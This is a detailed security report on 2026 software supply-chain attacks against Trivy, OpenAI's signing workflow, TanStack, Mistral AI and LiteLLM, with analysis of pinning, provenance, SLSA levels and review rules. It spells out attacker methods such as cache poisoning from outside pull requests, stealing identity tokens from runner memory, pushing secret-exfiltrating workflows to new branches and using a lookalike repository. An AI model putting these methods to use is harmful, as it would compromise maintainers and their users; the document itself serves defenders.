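Some pinned workflows still ran malicious code because, before April 9, 2025, the Trivy action called setup-trivy by a tag. A workflow pinned to an older commit of the Trivy action could therefore load a safe copy of that action and a malicious copy of setup-trivy. Nesbitt describes a similar hidden dependency in cibuildwheel, a tool that about 2,700 release workflows use to build Python packages. When it runs, it downloads Python interpreters and other programs from seven hosts without checking them against recorded digests.

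A project can also protect its users by making its own tags immovable. GitHub offers immutable releases, whose tags and files nobody can change after publication. The advisory says this feature protected version 0.35.0 because the maintainers had switched it on before publishing that version. Another reason the tag was not moved, according to Aqua's post, is that it already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their malicious versions, and moving it might have drawn attention to the latest release. The Trivy case is therefore only weak evidence that immutable releases stop attackers.

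GitHub's immutable releases feature also hindered the repair. GitHub treated the moved tags as immutable releases, so the maintainers could not recreate the old tags after deleting them. They published replacements with a "v" in front of the number, and anyone who used an old tag had to edit their workflow. Aqua warns that GitHub had displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious versions, which the attackers may have arranged on purpose.

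The Eclipse Foundation advises projects to use GitHub rulesets to block changes to tags now, without waiting to adopt immutable releases. It also recommends replacing personal access tokens in automation with tokens that expire after an hour. A ruleset would help less if the stolen account could edit it, and BoostSecurity thinks aqua-bot's token probably had some administrator rights.

### How many projects pin

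Few projects pin every third-party step. Nesbitt's scan of PyPI projects on May 9–11, 2026, found at least one unpinned step in about 86,000 repositories, or 91% of those that used any third-party step. Pinning is no more common in release jobs, where credentials are most exposed. For example, a popular step for creating GitHub releases was unpinned in 93.7% of the release jobs that ran it alongside the PyPI upload step. The main exception was StepSecurity's Harden-Runner, a security tool that was unpinned in only 2.4% of the release jobs that used it, presumably because people who install such tools are more careful.

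Nesbitt also scanned PyPI's most critical packages repeatedly and found that unpinned steps fell from 7,446 on April 6 to 6,320 on April 28, then rose to 6,406 on May 11. Nesbitt attributes the fall to publicity about attacks, including the one on Trivy. But the Trivy attack came more than two weeks before the first scan, so an attack on another Python package in April may explain more of the change. A month after the Trivy attack, 403 PyPI packages still referred to Trivy's action by tag.

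The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that the foundation's staff disabled outside actions they had previously allowed, even though some builds might fail, and required projects to get them approved again. In March 2026 GitHub announced plans for a lockfile that would record the digests of a workflow's steps, including nested ones. In May, Nesbitt pointed out that GitHub had not committed to a date for it.

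### A floating tag in OpenAI's signing workflow

OpenAI's workflow for signing its Mac apps had a similar weakness and ran malicious code from the Axios library on March 31, 2026. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026), the attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published two new, poisoned versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, instead of altering old ones. Both installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

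OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (April 10, 2026) confirms that the workflow downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other Mac apps as OpenAI's. OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfiguration in the workflow. One of its actions "used a floating tag, as opposed to a specific commit hash", and the workflow had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package installer ignore versions published too recently.

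Pinning an action to a digest fixes the action's own code, but if that code installs the newest version of Axios each time, it will still fetch a malicious release when that is the newest. A minimum release age addresses this by giving other people time to discover the problem before a team installs the release. It also delays urgent security fixes, so teams need a way to make exceptions. OpenAI did not explain how the floating tag led to the malicious version of Axios.

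With a floating tag, the approved definition is whatever the tag currently points to, so a drift detector would have had no fixed value to compare against unless someone had recorded one separately.

OpenAI thought the certificate had probably not been stolen, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the job received the certificate. It planned to wait until May 8 to revoke the old certificate, because revoking it immediately could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. Meanwhile, it worked with Apple to prevent anyone from getting new software approved under that certificate.

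### PyPI's warnings about new releases

Users of a published package can't see the pipeline's files, but they can compare a new release with earlier ones. PyPI's security documentation describes this comparison as one of the main purposes of attestations. If releases start to come from a different publisher, control of the project may have changed.

In November 2026 PyPI added such comparisons to its website. PyPI (2026) describes a security tab on each project's page that shows which files have attestations and where they came from. The site also displays four kinds of warning, whose triggers Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* explains:

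| Warning | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Incomplete provenance | Only some files in the release have attestations |
| Inconsistent provenance | Files in the same release come from different repositories or build systems |
| Change of provenance | The release comes from a different repository or workflow than an earlier version |
| Loss of provenance | The project used to provide attestations and this release has none |

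These warnings would have caught only two of the four malicious Ultralytics releases of 2024. PyPI would have reported a loss of provenance for the two that the attacker uploaded with a stolen token, but shown no warning for the two that came from the project's usual repository and workflow.

The warnings appear on a web page, and most pipelines install packages without anyone opening it. A lockfile could bring the same check into the installer. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that Python's standard lockfile format can record each file's publisher, including the repository, workflow and environment. A tool that updates the lockfile could then refuse a new version from an unexpected publisher, or at least ask the user about it.

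People who do open the page may not understand it. Interviews behind the redesign, described in OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026), found that less experienced users may lack the knowledge to interpret technical details and that most users care more about a package's usefulness than its security. PyPI therefore explains each state in plain language. The interviews came before the redesign, so they can't show whether anyone acts on the new warnings.

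Since July 2026, PyPI has also refused new files for releases more than 14 days old. An attacker who steals a token can still publish a new version, but can't add a malicious file to a version that users have trusted for months.

### False alarms, late alarms and bad baselines

Many differences are harmless. Maintainers of GitHub Actions often move a broad tag such as "v4" deliberately, so that users get each new 4.x release. People would soon ignore a detector that raised an alarm every time, but a change to an exact version such as 0.28.0 is nearly always worth investigating. PyPI's warnings can also have innocent causes, such as an organization renaming itself or moving its code.

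An alarm may also come too late. Suppose an attacker moves a tag for 12 hours and then restores it, and a team checks its tags once a day at a random time. The check has a one in two chance of catching the change, and only one in eight if the attacker restores the tag after three hours. An hourly check would detect either attack, but any workflow that had already run the attacker's code would have lost its secrets. The comparison therefore has to happen before a pipeline runs the code, as pinning ensures. Late detection is more useful for deployed models, because the wrong model could otherwise answer customers for weeks.

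Users can't always rely on the affected project to warn them. Aqua's timeline says the maintainers contained the attack at 20:38 UTC on March 19, but the same post lists the main action as dangerous until 05:40 the next morning. Meanwhile, someone using aqua-bot's account deleted the online discussion where users were sharing information. BoostSecurity counted 47 fake accounts that posted empty praise in the replacement discussion within 12 seconds. Trivy maintainer itaysk (2026) wrote in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that the project had since reset all its credentials and begun monitoring its release pipeline for unexpected changes.

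Drift detection fails most awkwardly when the approved state is itself malicious. In Trivy's own release workflow, the attackers took advantage of pinning's good reputation. They replaced a reference to GitHub's standard step for downloading code with the digest of a fake version, added a message about correct pinning, and hid the edit among changes to quotation marks. To a reviewer, the change would have looked like a security improvement. The reviewer could have exposed it by checking the official repository, where the pinned commit did not belong to any branch.

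Automatic updates can bring in malicious code even when a project pins an action to a digest. k8gb, an open-source Kubernetes project, had pinned Trivy's action this way. During the attack, Renovate, a bot that keeps dependencies current, opened a pull request that changed the digest to that of the malicious commit, and the project's workflow ran the new code. Sharma, whose company StepSecurity makes Harden-Runner, reports that the tool flagged the run because it contacted an internet address that had not appeared in the workflow's earlier runs. Harden-Runner can also block connections to unapproved addresses, but only if the project has already turned that option on.

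## Malicious packages with valid provenance at TanStack and Mistral AI (2026)

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages in six minutes. The packages belong to TanStack, an open-source project whose JavaScript libraries have millions of downloads a week. Every malicious version had valid provenance that listed TanStack's own repository and release workflow, so a user who compared it with the provenance of earlier releases would have found nothing odd. The malware went on to infect two devices at OpenAI and more than 170 packages, including the software that developers use to call Mistral AI's models.

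### From a pull request to npm

TanStack's *Postmortem*, which the project's founder, Tanner Linsley, wrote the same day, lists three weaknesses that the attacker linked together.

1. A workflow that measured how proposed changes affected the size of the packages ran outsiders' code with the main repository's privileges. It used the same risky trigger as the formatting workflow at Ultralytics.
2. That workflow could write to the cache from which the release workflow later restored its files.
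3. The release workflow had permission to request an identity token for publishing, and any program running on its machine could copy the token from memory.

The attacker opened a pull request on the morning of May 11. TanStack's ordinary tests never ran on it because they needed a maintainer's approval, but the size check started automatically and saved 1.1 GB of poisoned files to the cache. Two minutes later the attacker reset the pull request so that it changed nothing, and closed it.

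The files stayed in the cache for nearly eight hours, until a maintainer merged an unrelated fix and triggered the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache, which put the attacker's programs on a fresh GitHub-hosted runner. The tests then failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the malware obtained an identity token anyway and uploaded packages to npm directly. A second merge a minute later triggered another run with the same result.

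TanStack had already tried to isolate the job that ran outsiders' code by separating it from the job that posted comments and giving it read-only permissions. But GitHub saved caches with an internal token that those permissions didn't cover, so the two workflows still shared a writable cache.

TanStack had no alert of its own. An outside researcher posted a full analysis about half an hour after the first upload, and VentureBeat reports that a scanner from the security firm Socket flagged all 84 versions within six minutes of publication. Removing them took longer because npm doesn't let maintainers delete a version that other packages depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's staff to do it, and people could still install the malware in the meantime.

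### Mistral AI's packages

The malware ran when someone installed an affected package. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official advisory, reports that the malware collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials. It then looked for npm packages that the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts 404 malicious versions across more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a group that researchers also link to the attack on Trivy.

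The infected packages fetched code from an address in TanStack's repository, and SafeDep concluded from this that the attacker must have had write access to it. According to OSV, the attacker only needed a fork, because GitHub serves commits from a fork under the original repository's address.

Mistral (2026) says its investigation found an affected developer device and no effect on the company's infrastructure. The attackers published nine malicious versions of its three npm packages, but these failed because they tried to run a missing file. The malicious version of its Python client, 2.4.6, did work. It started collecting credentials as soon as a program on a Linux machine imported it, and it stayed on PyPI for about three hours.

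Mistral normally releases the Python client through trusted publishing. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) states that the upload of 2.4.6 bypassed that pipeline and that the repository has no tag, commit or workflow run for it. The attackers must therefore have had another way to upload to PyPI. SafeDep could not determine what it was, and notes that the npm malware didn't look for PyPI credentials.

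None of these accounts says whether Mistral's malicious packages carried valid provenance, as TanStack's did. The Python release almost certainly had none from Mistral's pipeline, because Mistral's workflow never ran. A PyPI attestation needs a certificate for the publishing workflow, as Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains. The npm versions probably had none either if the malware published them from the developer's device, because a laptop has no workflow identity to sign with.

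### OpenAI's infected devices

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and, through them, some of the company's internal code repositories. The attackers took "only limited credential material". OpenAI found no evidence that they had accessed user data, altered its software or misused the stolen credentials.

The affected repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so OpenAI replaced them. Mac users had until June 12 to update their apps, about two months after the Axios attack had forced a similar update. As it did then, OpenAI arranged for new software signed with the old certificate to be blocked, and it delayed revoking the certificate.

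After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun to introduce a minimum release age for packages, along with software that checks the provenance of new ones. The two devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The minimum release age must be the setting that would have blocked it, because a provenance check would have accepted TanStack's packages.

### Was it Level 3?

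The provenance was genuine because the malware ran inside TanStack's real release workflow, used that workflow's identity token to get a certificate from Sigstore, and signed the attestations. They correctly recorded that a GitHub-hosted runner had built the packages from TanStack's router repository, using the release workflow on the main branch. Such attestations don't record the contents of the cache. They also identify the workflow but not the step, so they didn't show that the publishing step had never run.

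Limiting TanStack's trusted publishing to one workflow on one branch would not have been enough to stop the attack, because the malware was running in the right workflow on the right branch. Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs told VentureBeat that the problem was the scope of trusted publishing, and called this limit "a one-line configuration fix". VentureBeat's checklist goes further and recommends letting only the publishing job request a token and starting that job without a shared cache. These measures would have kept the token away from the malware in the test phase, but they would not have stopped the publishing job from uploading packages altered during the build.

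VentureBeat also wrote that every malicious version carried valid "SLSA Build Level 3" provenance, and SC Media's *‘Mini’ Shai-Hulud attack compromises hundreds of npm, PyPI packages* used the same label. SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 adds three isolation requirements:

- A build can't plant false entries in a cache that another build uses.
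- A build can't get at the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- A build can't leave anything behind that affects a later build.

The attack broke all three requirements, so the maintainers are right about the level. They are also right that a platform that met the first requirement would have blocked the attacker's route. But developers reach Level 3 on GitHub by calling a shared workflow, which at the time would have used the same repository cache as everything else. If that workflow restored packages from the cache, it would have restored the poisoned ones. In practice, Level 3 on GitHub seems to have depended on the shared workflow's author knowing not to restore packages from the cache.

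The reporters' mistake was also easy to make because a level describes the build platform, and readers of an attestation can't tell which level applies without knowing how that platform works.

Even a true Level 3 platform would leave other routes open. It would still build a malicious change that had passed review, or a package that depended on a compromised library. SLSA doesn't assess whether a workflow's trigger is safe, so an outsider's code could still steal any other credentials the size check could reach. Protecting the signing key also doesn't protect the permission to upload, so malicious code that got into a release job by another route, such as a compromised dependency, could upload a package to npm without provenance. npm's client doesn't check provenance by default, so most users would install the package anyway.

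### What would have caught it

SLSA's maintainers suggest several additions to build provenance. They would have had very different effects on the two cases.

| Addition | TanStack's packages | Mistral's Python client |
|---|---|---|
| Source attestations, which record how a commit was made and reviewed | Not caught | Caught, if users required them |
| A policy on the expected builder and workflow | Not caught | Caught, if the policy rejected missing provenance |
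| Independent rebuilding | Caught | Caught |
| An alert when a failed run publishes | Caught after the first uploads | Not caught |

Source attestations would not have helped TanStack's users because both release runs started from genuine fixes that a maintainer had merged. The malicious code was in the cache and was never on the main branch. The maintainers acknowledge that a check that the packages came from the expected builder would also have passed.

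An independent rebuilder is an organization that builds packages from the published source on its own machines. It doesn't share the original project's cache, so a user who installed TanStack's packages from a rebuilder would have received clean ones. If the build is reproducible, the rebuilder can also compare its copy with the one on npm. For Mistral's version 2.4.6, a rebuilder would have found no source to build. But somebody has to pay for the rebuilding, and a rebuilder that downloads the same malicious dependency will produce the same malicious package. For the example team, a rebuilder could handle the container image's ordinary software but not, in practice, the fine-tuned weights.

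The alert takes the least effort of the four. Both of TanStack's release runs failed, and a failed run should not have published anything. The first run failed eight seconds after its uploads. An automatic response to that failure would have had more than five minutes to cancel the second run and prevent the release of about half of the 84 versions.

The maintainers estimate that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems too high, because the outside researcher raised the alarm within about half an hour, and much of the remaining delay came from npm's removal process. The alert also depended on luck, since the tests failed because the malware broke them, according to TanStack's postmortem, and a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. A better rule would raise an alarm whenever a package appears on npm and the workflow's publishing step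 hasn't run. TanStack proposed something similar, but this rule would also miss malware that let the normal step upload the package.

In response, TanStack removed the unsafe workflow pattern, emptied its caches and pinned third-party steps to digests. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) adds that TanStack tightened its publishing controls. Pinning was worth doing, but the attacker didn't need to alter any third-party step.

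### What GitHub and npm changed

GitHub changed both npm and GitHub Actions between March and July 2026. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes the changes as ways to break particular links in these attacks. The three relevant links in the TanStack attack are the size check, the cache and the identity token.

The size check used GitHub's standard download step to fetch the outsider's code in a way that the step's new version blocks. On July 16 GitHub extended the block to older versions, but only for workflows that follow a broad tag such as "v4". InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) says that the change reaches pipelines pinned to an earlier release, which is wrong for any pipeline pinned to an exact version or a digest. TanStack's workflow used an exact version, 6.0.2,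 so it would have stayed vulnerable until someone upgraded the step. The advice to pin every step therefore has a drawback, because pinned workflows don't receive security fixes automatically.

The read-only cache that GitHub introduced in June is a more reliable fix because GitHub enforces it on its own servers. If a run like TanStack's size check tries to save files to the main branch's cache, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues without saving. This closes the route the attacker used at TanStack, whichever versions a workflow pins.

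An outsider may still be able to poison the cache by influencing a run that can write to it, such as a scheduled or manually started one. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* adds that companies running GitHub on their own servers may not have the restriction. It also notes that GitHub's audit log records some cache deletions but has no documented entry for saves, which makes poisoning hard to investigate. Some tool makers have gone further than GitHub. *Disable automatic caching for sensitive events* (Stillhammer, 2026) changed the step that installs uv so that it no longer caches by default in release runs.

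None of the changes stops malicious code in a release job from taking the job's identity token. A network firewall for GitHub's runners might reveal the theft, but it is a technical preview and only logs connections. Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May, offers stronger protection. A workflow can upload a version, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. TanStack's 84 versions would have waited for approval, and a maintainer could have noticed that they came from failed runs. If the malware had hidden itself better, the maintainer might have approved what looked like an expected release.

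Staged publishing and trusted publishing are both optional. InfoQ notes that GitHub's automatic changes are moderate, while the strongest remain opt-in. Some developers in the online discussion that InfoQ summarizes would prefer package authors to sign their own releases, as Linux distributions have long done. One replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and updates arrive with a delay, and that a compromised build system will sign compromised packages. The TanStack attack supports that reply, since the project's own pipeline signed the malicious packages. An author's signature would have helped only if the author made it outside the pipeline and npm's client rejected packages without one.

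Other changes limit how fast malware spreads after publication. Dependabot now waits until a release is three days old before proposing it as a routine update, far longer than researchers took to find the TanStack malware. Version 12 of npm's client blocks install scripts and dependencies fetched from GitHub addresses unless the user allows them, and the infected TanStack packages needed both to run their malware. The npm change doesn't protect Python users, and the malicious version of Mistral's Python client ran on import without an install script.

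## Reviewed and signed releases at LiteLLM (2026)

LiteLLM, an open-source AI project, suffered two attacks in 2026. The first attackers needed only one stolen upload token. The project then adopted most of the six defences, and the second attacker had to get past them.

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. Many companies run it as a gateway, a server that handles all their requests to AI providers, so it often holds the keys to their accounts with those providers. The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

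### The stolen token of March

On March 24 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that they uploaded the files directly, without using the project's pipeline, and that the source code on GitHub stayed clean. The malware collected passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials. PyPI quarantined both versions about 40 minutes after the first upload.

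In August the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image installs fixed versions of its dependencies.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, list three causes of the credential leak: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, that environment held permanent upload credentials, and the pipeline installed the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. They believe a compromised copy of Trivy read the credentials. PyPI (2026) also attributes the leak to Trivy.

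BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* casts doubt on whether a malicious copy of Trivy was the route into LiteLLM. The firm's researchers sampled logs of LiteLLM's pipeline runs from March 19 to 24, and every run had installed the clean version. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows also didn't use the Trivy action whose tags the attackers had moved. A run outside the sample could still have installed a malicious copy, so the route remains uncertain. Replacing the permanent credentials made sense in any case, because they could leak in many ways.

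### What the project added

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and pinned its GitHub Actions. On March 30 it published version 1.83.0 through a new pipeline, which Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, describes. By October the project had these controls:

- A separate release repository. Tests and security scans run elsewhere, in isolated environments, so a compromised scanner can't easily reach the release credentials.
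- Trusted publishing to PyPI, which removes the permanent upload token that the March attackers used.
- Signed container images. LiteLLM signed every image with the same Cosign key and kept the public half in its main repository.
- Immutable version tags on Docker Hub, so that nobody can replace an image after its release. In the spring, LiteLLM was still planning the same for GitHub's container registry.
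- Approval from one device. An authorized engineer starts a release, and a special account has to approve it. That account works only on one particular laptop in LiteLLM's office.

LiteLLM also planned to add SLSA build provenance. Together, these controls would have stopped the March attackers from uploading directly to PyPI, because there would have been no upload token to steal.

### How the October attacker got past the controls

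On October 21, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account. Earlier reports give the company's first theory, which it corrected two days later, that the attacker had probably taken GitHub tokens from the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server.

The attack began on May 27, when someone mistakenly committed a configuration file to one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that lets AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The team quickly overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, which still worked four and a half months later.

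The tool opened pull requests with a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. LiteLLM could have given it an account of its own with access to a few repositories. On October 10 the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied this token, which gave control over every repository. GitHub normally asks an owner to log in again before sensitive changes, but it doesn't do so for this type of token.

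The attacker then pushed new workflows to branches of LiteLLM's internal repositories. The workflows sent out any secrets they could reach, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. LiteLLM had deleted about 6,000 old branches after the March attack to make this kind of abuse harder, but an attacker with write access can create a new branch.

With three accounts, the attacker could propose a change under one name and approve it under another. The attacker first targeted the release repository, proposing a change that would make it fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. Only a few people could approve changes there, and the attacker couldn't get an approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the repository's restrictions and push the change directly.

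The office-laptop rule should have been the next obstacle, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier in the week so that any two engineers could together start and approve a release. At the time, the company was releasing far more fixes for older versions than usual. It was also publishing every release twice, because it had set up a private registry to give enterprise customers an early fix for a critical flaw. LiteLLM (2026) writes that its release engineers spent most of three weeks on this work.

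The attacker started the release with one stolen account and approved it with another. According to Help Net Security, the attacker also deleted workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

| Control added after March | State on October 21 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate release repository | In use | The attacker changed the release repository itself |
| Restricted approval of changes | In force until the owner's token disabled it | Blocked the first attempt |
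| Approval from one device | Relaxed that week | A second stolen account approved the release |
| Trusted publishing | In use | PyPI accepted an upload from the genuine workflow |
| Signed images | In use | The pipeline signed the malicious images |
| Immutable tags | In use for version tags | Movable tags such as "latest" pointed to the malicious image |

The last three controls deal with attackers outside the pipeline, but this one was inside it. Immutable tags could not have protected the "latest" tag anyway, because that tag has to move with every release.

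Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax the approval rule too. They think the attacker preferred the stolen accounts because changing more rules would have left more traces in the audit log. The attack may therefore have succeeded even without LiteLLM's temporary exception, but the exception saved the attacker a conspicuous step.

### Two hours of exposure

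The two attacks compare as follows.

| | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Route to PyPI | Direct upload with a stolen token | The project's own release workflow |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 h 44 min (11:39 to 13:23 UTC) |
| Container images | Official images clean | Malicious for 2 h 34 min (11:46 to 14:20 UTC) |
| Known scale | Stolen data linked to 2,488 corporate domains | About 49,000 downloads from PyPI |

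The cloud security firm Wiz estimated the downloads using ClickPy, a database of PyPI downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The estimate doesn't cover container images. It also doesn't measure how many machines the malware infected, because one company's automated tests can download the same package hundreds of times.

A rough calculation suggests that most users did not receive the malicious version. At 23 million downloads a week, LiteLLM would average about 237,000 in 1 hour 44 minutes. The 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0 are about a fifth of that. Many of the other downloads probably came from pipelines that had pinned an older version. A minimum release age of one day would have protected users in both attacks.

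LiteLLM noticed the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC, before 6 a.m. in California. Removing the container images took longer than removing the PyPI package because the company had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade magazine article, reports that the malicious tags were gone from GitHub's container registry by about 13:51, half an hour before the last images were removed.

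The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program never used LiteLLM. It took cloud credentials, SSH keys and browser logins, and looked for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read the provider keys in the gateway's database. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, writes that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. Criminals use stolen accounts to run models at the victim's expense. As of October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through this release.

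### How mandatory review of pipeline changes works

Mandatory review takes more than a single setting. On GitHub, a team needs five rules.

1. Protected branches. Nobody can push directly to the main branch or rewrite its history. Every change arrives as a pull request and needs an approval from someone else. GitHub should also cancel the approval if the author adds anything afterwards, because otherwise an author could get a harmless change approved and then slip in a malicious one.
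2. Named owners for pipeline files. A file called CODEOWNERS lists who must approve changes to which folders. The example team could name two of its five members for the folder that holds its workflows, and for the CODEOWNERS file itself. Their colleagues could still approve changes to the training code, but not a new pipeline step. A restriction on who could approve changes blocked the first attempt at LiteLLM.
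3. Separate approval to publish. The release job waits until a named person approves it, and it gets its upload credential only then. This matters because a release can contain weeks of changes, and because an intruder may be able to start the release workflow without changing any file.
4. No self-approval. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. For releases, a team has to switch on a similar rule, or the engineer who starts a release may be able to approve it too.
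5. No silent bypass. GitHub's branch protection exempts administrators by default, so a team has to remove that exemption. It should also send a copy of the audit log to a system outside GitHub and alert several people whenever someone weakens a rule.

One person who controls two accounts can satisfy the fourth rule. An attacker did this at LiteLLM with two stolen accounts, and the researchers who broke into PyTorch in 2023 thought they could do the same with robot accounts. The office laptop was a better safeguard because it tied the approving account to a physical object, which nobody can use just by copying a token from a workflow or a server. Security keys, small devices that a person must touch to log in, could give a similar guarantee with less inconvenience, but only if every approval requires the key and a program can't approve with a saved token instead.

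Rule five can't be absolute, because somebody has to be able to change the settings. On GitHub, an organization's owners can remove any rule in a repository. LiteLLM had only two owners, according to IT-Administrator, but one owner's token was stored in an experimental tool. The example team could keep a separate owner account, use it only to change settings, and never create a long-lived token for it. The team would then do its everyday work on accounts that can't switch off a review rule.

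An alert might not have been quick enough at LiteLLM, since the malicious release went out at 4:40 a.m. in California. A check outside GitHub would have been more reliable, because a GitHub owner can't turn it off. npm's staged publishing is an example of such a check.

SLSA's Source track offers another outside check. If users had required two-person review of the release repository, the attacker's commit could not have qualified, because the repository's rules were off when it was pushed. Few users could require this of a project today, and those who did would need to verify it with records from GitHub, not from anything the attacker could edit.

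Review also takes time, which is why teams make exceptions. If the only approver is asleep or the only approved laptop is in a locked office, an urgent fix has to wait. LiteLLM could have kept its rule and set up a second locked device in another place. A team that can't avoid an exception should give it an end date and post it where everyone will see it.

A reviewer can also approve a harmful change. The fake version of GitHub's download step in Trivy's workflow looked like a security improvement. Nothing suggests that anyone at LiteLLM recognized the attacker's first proposal as malicious. The rule stopped it because the attacker lacked the right accounts. That protection is useful, but a proposal to change where the release repository gets its code is rare enough to deserve its own alert. LiteLLM learned of the attack only after the malicious version was public.

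### Workflow changes that nobody had to approve

Two campaigns in the autumn of 2026 hit projects without the review rule. In the first, the September GHAPPIER attack, an intruder who had the maintainer's account for only 105 minutes rewrote an npm package's release workflow. At LiteLLM, which required approvals, the attacker published the malicious release 11 days after stealing the owner's token, though the need for approvals may not explain all of the difference.

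The GHAPPIER attack worked because trusted publishing checks the names of the repository and the workflow file, not the file's contents. Trusted publishing removes the stored password, but an intruder who can rewrite the workflow file without renaming it can still publish.

Requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the edit, unless the intruder had also stolen that person's account. Many npm packages have only one maintainer, so no one else can approve changes. Staged publishing is the better option for these packages, because it requires a second factor that a stolen GitHub account doesn't provide.

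The second campaign, in October 2026, was a wave of workflow injection attacks, a variant of the earlier GhostAction campaign. In these attacks, the intruder uses a stolen account to add a workflow file to a repository. The workflow starts as soon as the file is added, reads the repository's secrets and sends them to the intruder. The security firm GitGuardian counted 3,325 secrets stolen from 817 repositories in the original GhostAction campaign of September 2025.

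Protecting only the main branch leaves a team's secrets open to anyone with write access, because GitHub will also run a workflow that someone pushes to a new, unprotected branch. The attacker at LiteLLM used this method to steal the two engineers' tokens before trying anything that needed approval.

A team can close this gap by using a GitHub environment to restrict its secrets to the main branch. Alternatively, if its GitHub plan allows, it can block everyone except the named owners from changing the workflow folder on any branch. The first option is simpler. With it, a stolen account at the example team could still run code on a GitHub machine but couldn't obtain the upload credentials or the key to the GPU cluster.

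| | GHAPPIER | October wave | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intruder changed | An existing release workflow | New workflow files | The source that the release repository used |
| Approval needed | None | None | Yes, until the owner's token removed the rule |
| What the intruder gained | A malicious release | Stored secrets | A malicious release |

### The lookalike repository

Version 1.107.0 came from Berri-AI/litellm, an attacker's copy of BerriAI/litellm, the repository of the company behind the project. The two names differ by one hyphen. Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records listed the copy as the source.

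A person who glances at the record would probably miss the hyphen. A program that compares the two names character by character would not, so several parties could have caught it:

- Users who run the image on a Kubernetes cluster could have told the admission controller to accept only images built from BerriAI/litellm. The signature on the image was valid, so a check of the signature alone would have let it through.
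- LiteLLM could have run the same comparison before publishing. It would have needed to run outside the release repository, because the attacker could edit everything inside.
- Anyone could have compared the PyPI package with the source code. The official 1.107.0 tag on GitHub didn't contain the malware, according to IT-Administrator. The package also contained Python startup files, which would stand out even to someone who couldn't read the compiled code.

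LiteLLM had made that last comparison by hand after the March attack, when it checked 20 earlier versions against their Git commits. If it had repeated the check automatically after each release, it might have found the problem within minutes.

PyPI was in a worse position. Trusted publishing correctly identified the upload as coming from LiteLLM's release workflow, but that workflow is in a separate repository from the code, and PyPI checks only the workflow's repository. The warnings that PyPI introduced in November probably wouldn't have flagged the upload either, because the publisher hadn't changed.

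Users also can't count on the next attacker to leave the name in the record. If the workflow writes the record, anyone who controls the workflow can put the genuine name in it. A SLSA Build Level 3 platform would make this harder, but its records may leave out some dependencies. LiteLLM's release repository fetched the code from a second repository, so a verifier would have to check that the record lists that repository as an external parameter.

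### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

LiteLLM first locked its public registries. It then removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account it was sure the attacker hadn't touched. The company assumed the attacker had copied every credential it owned and began revoking them all, including those for outside services. This was much more work than revoking one master key in May would have been.

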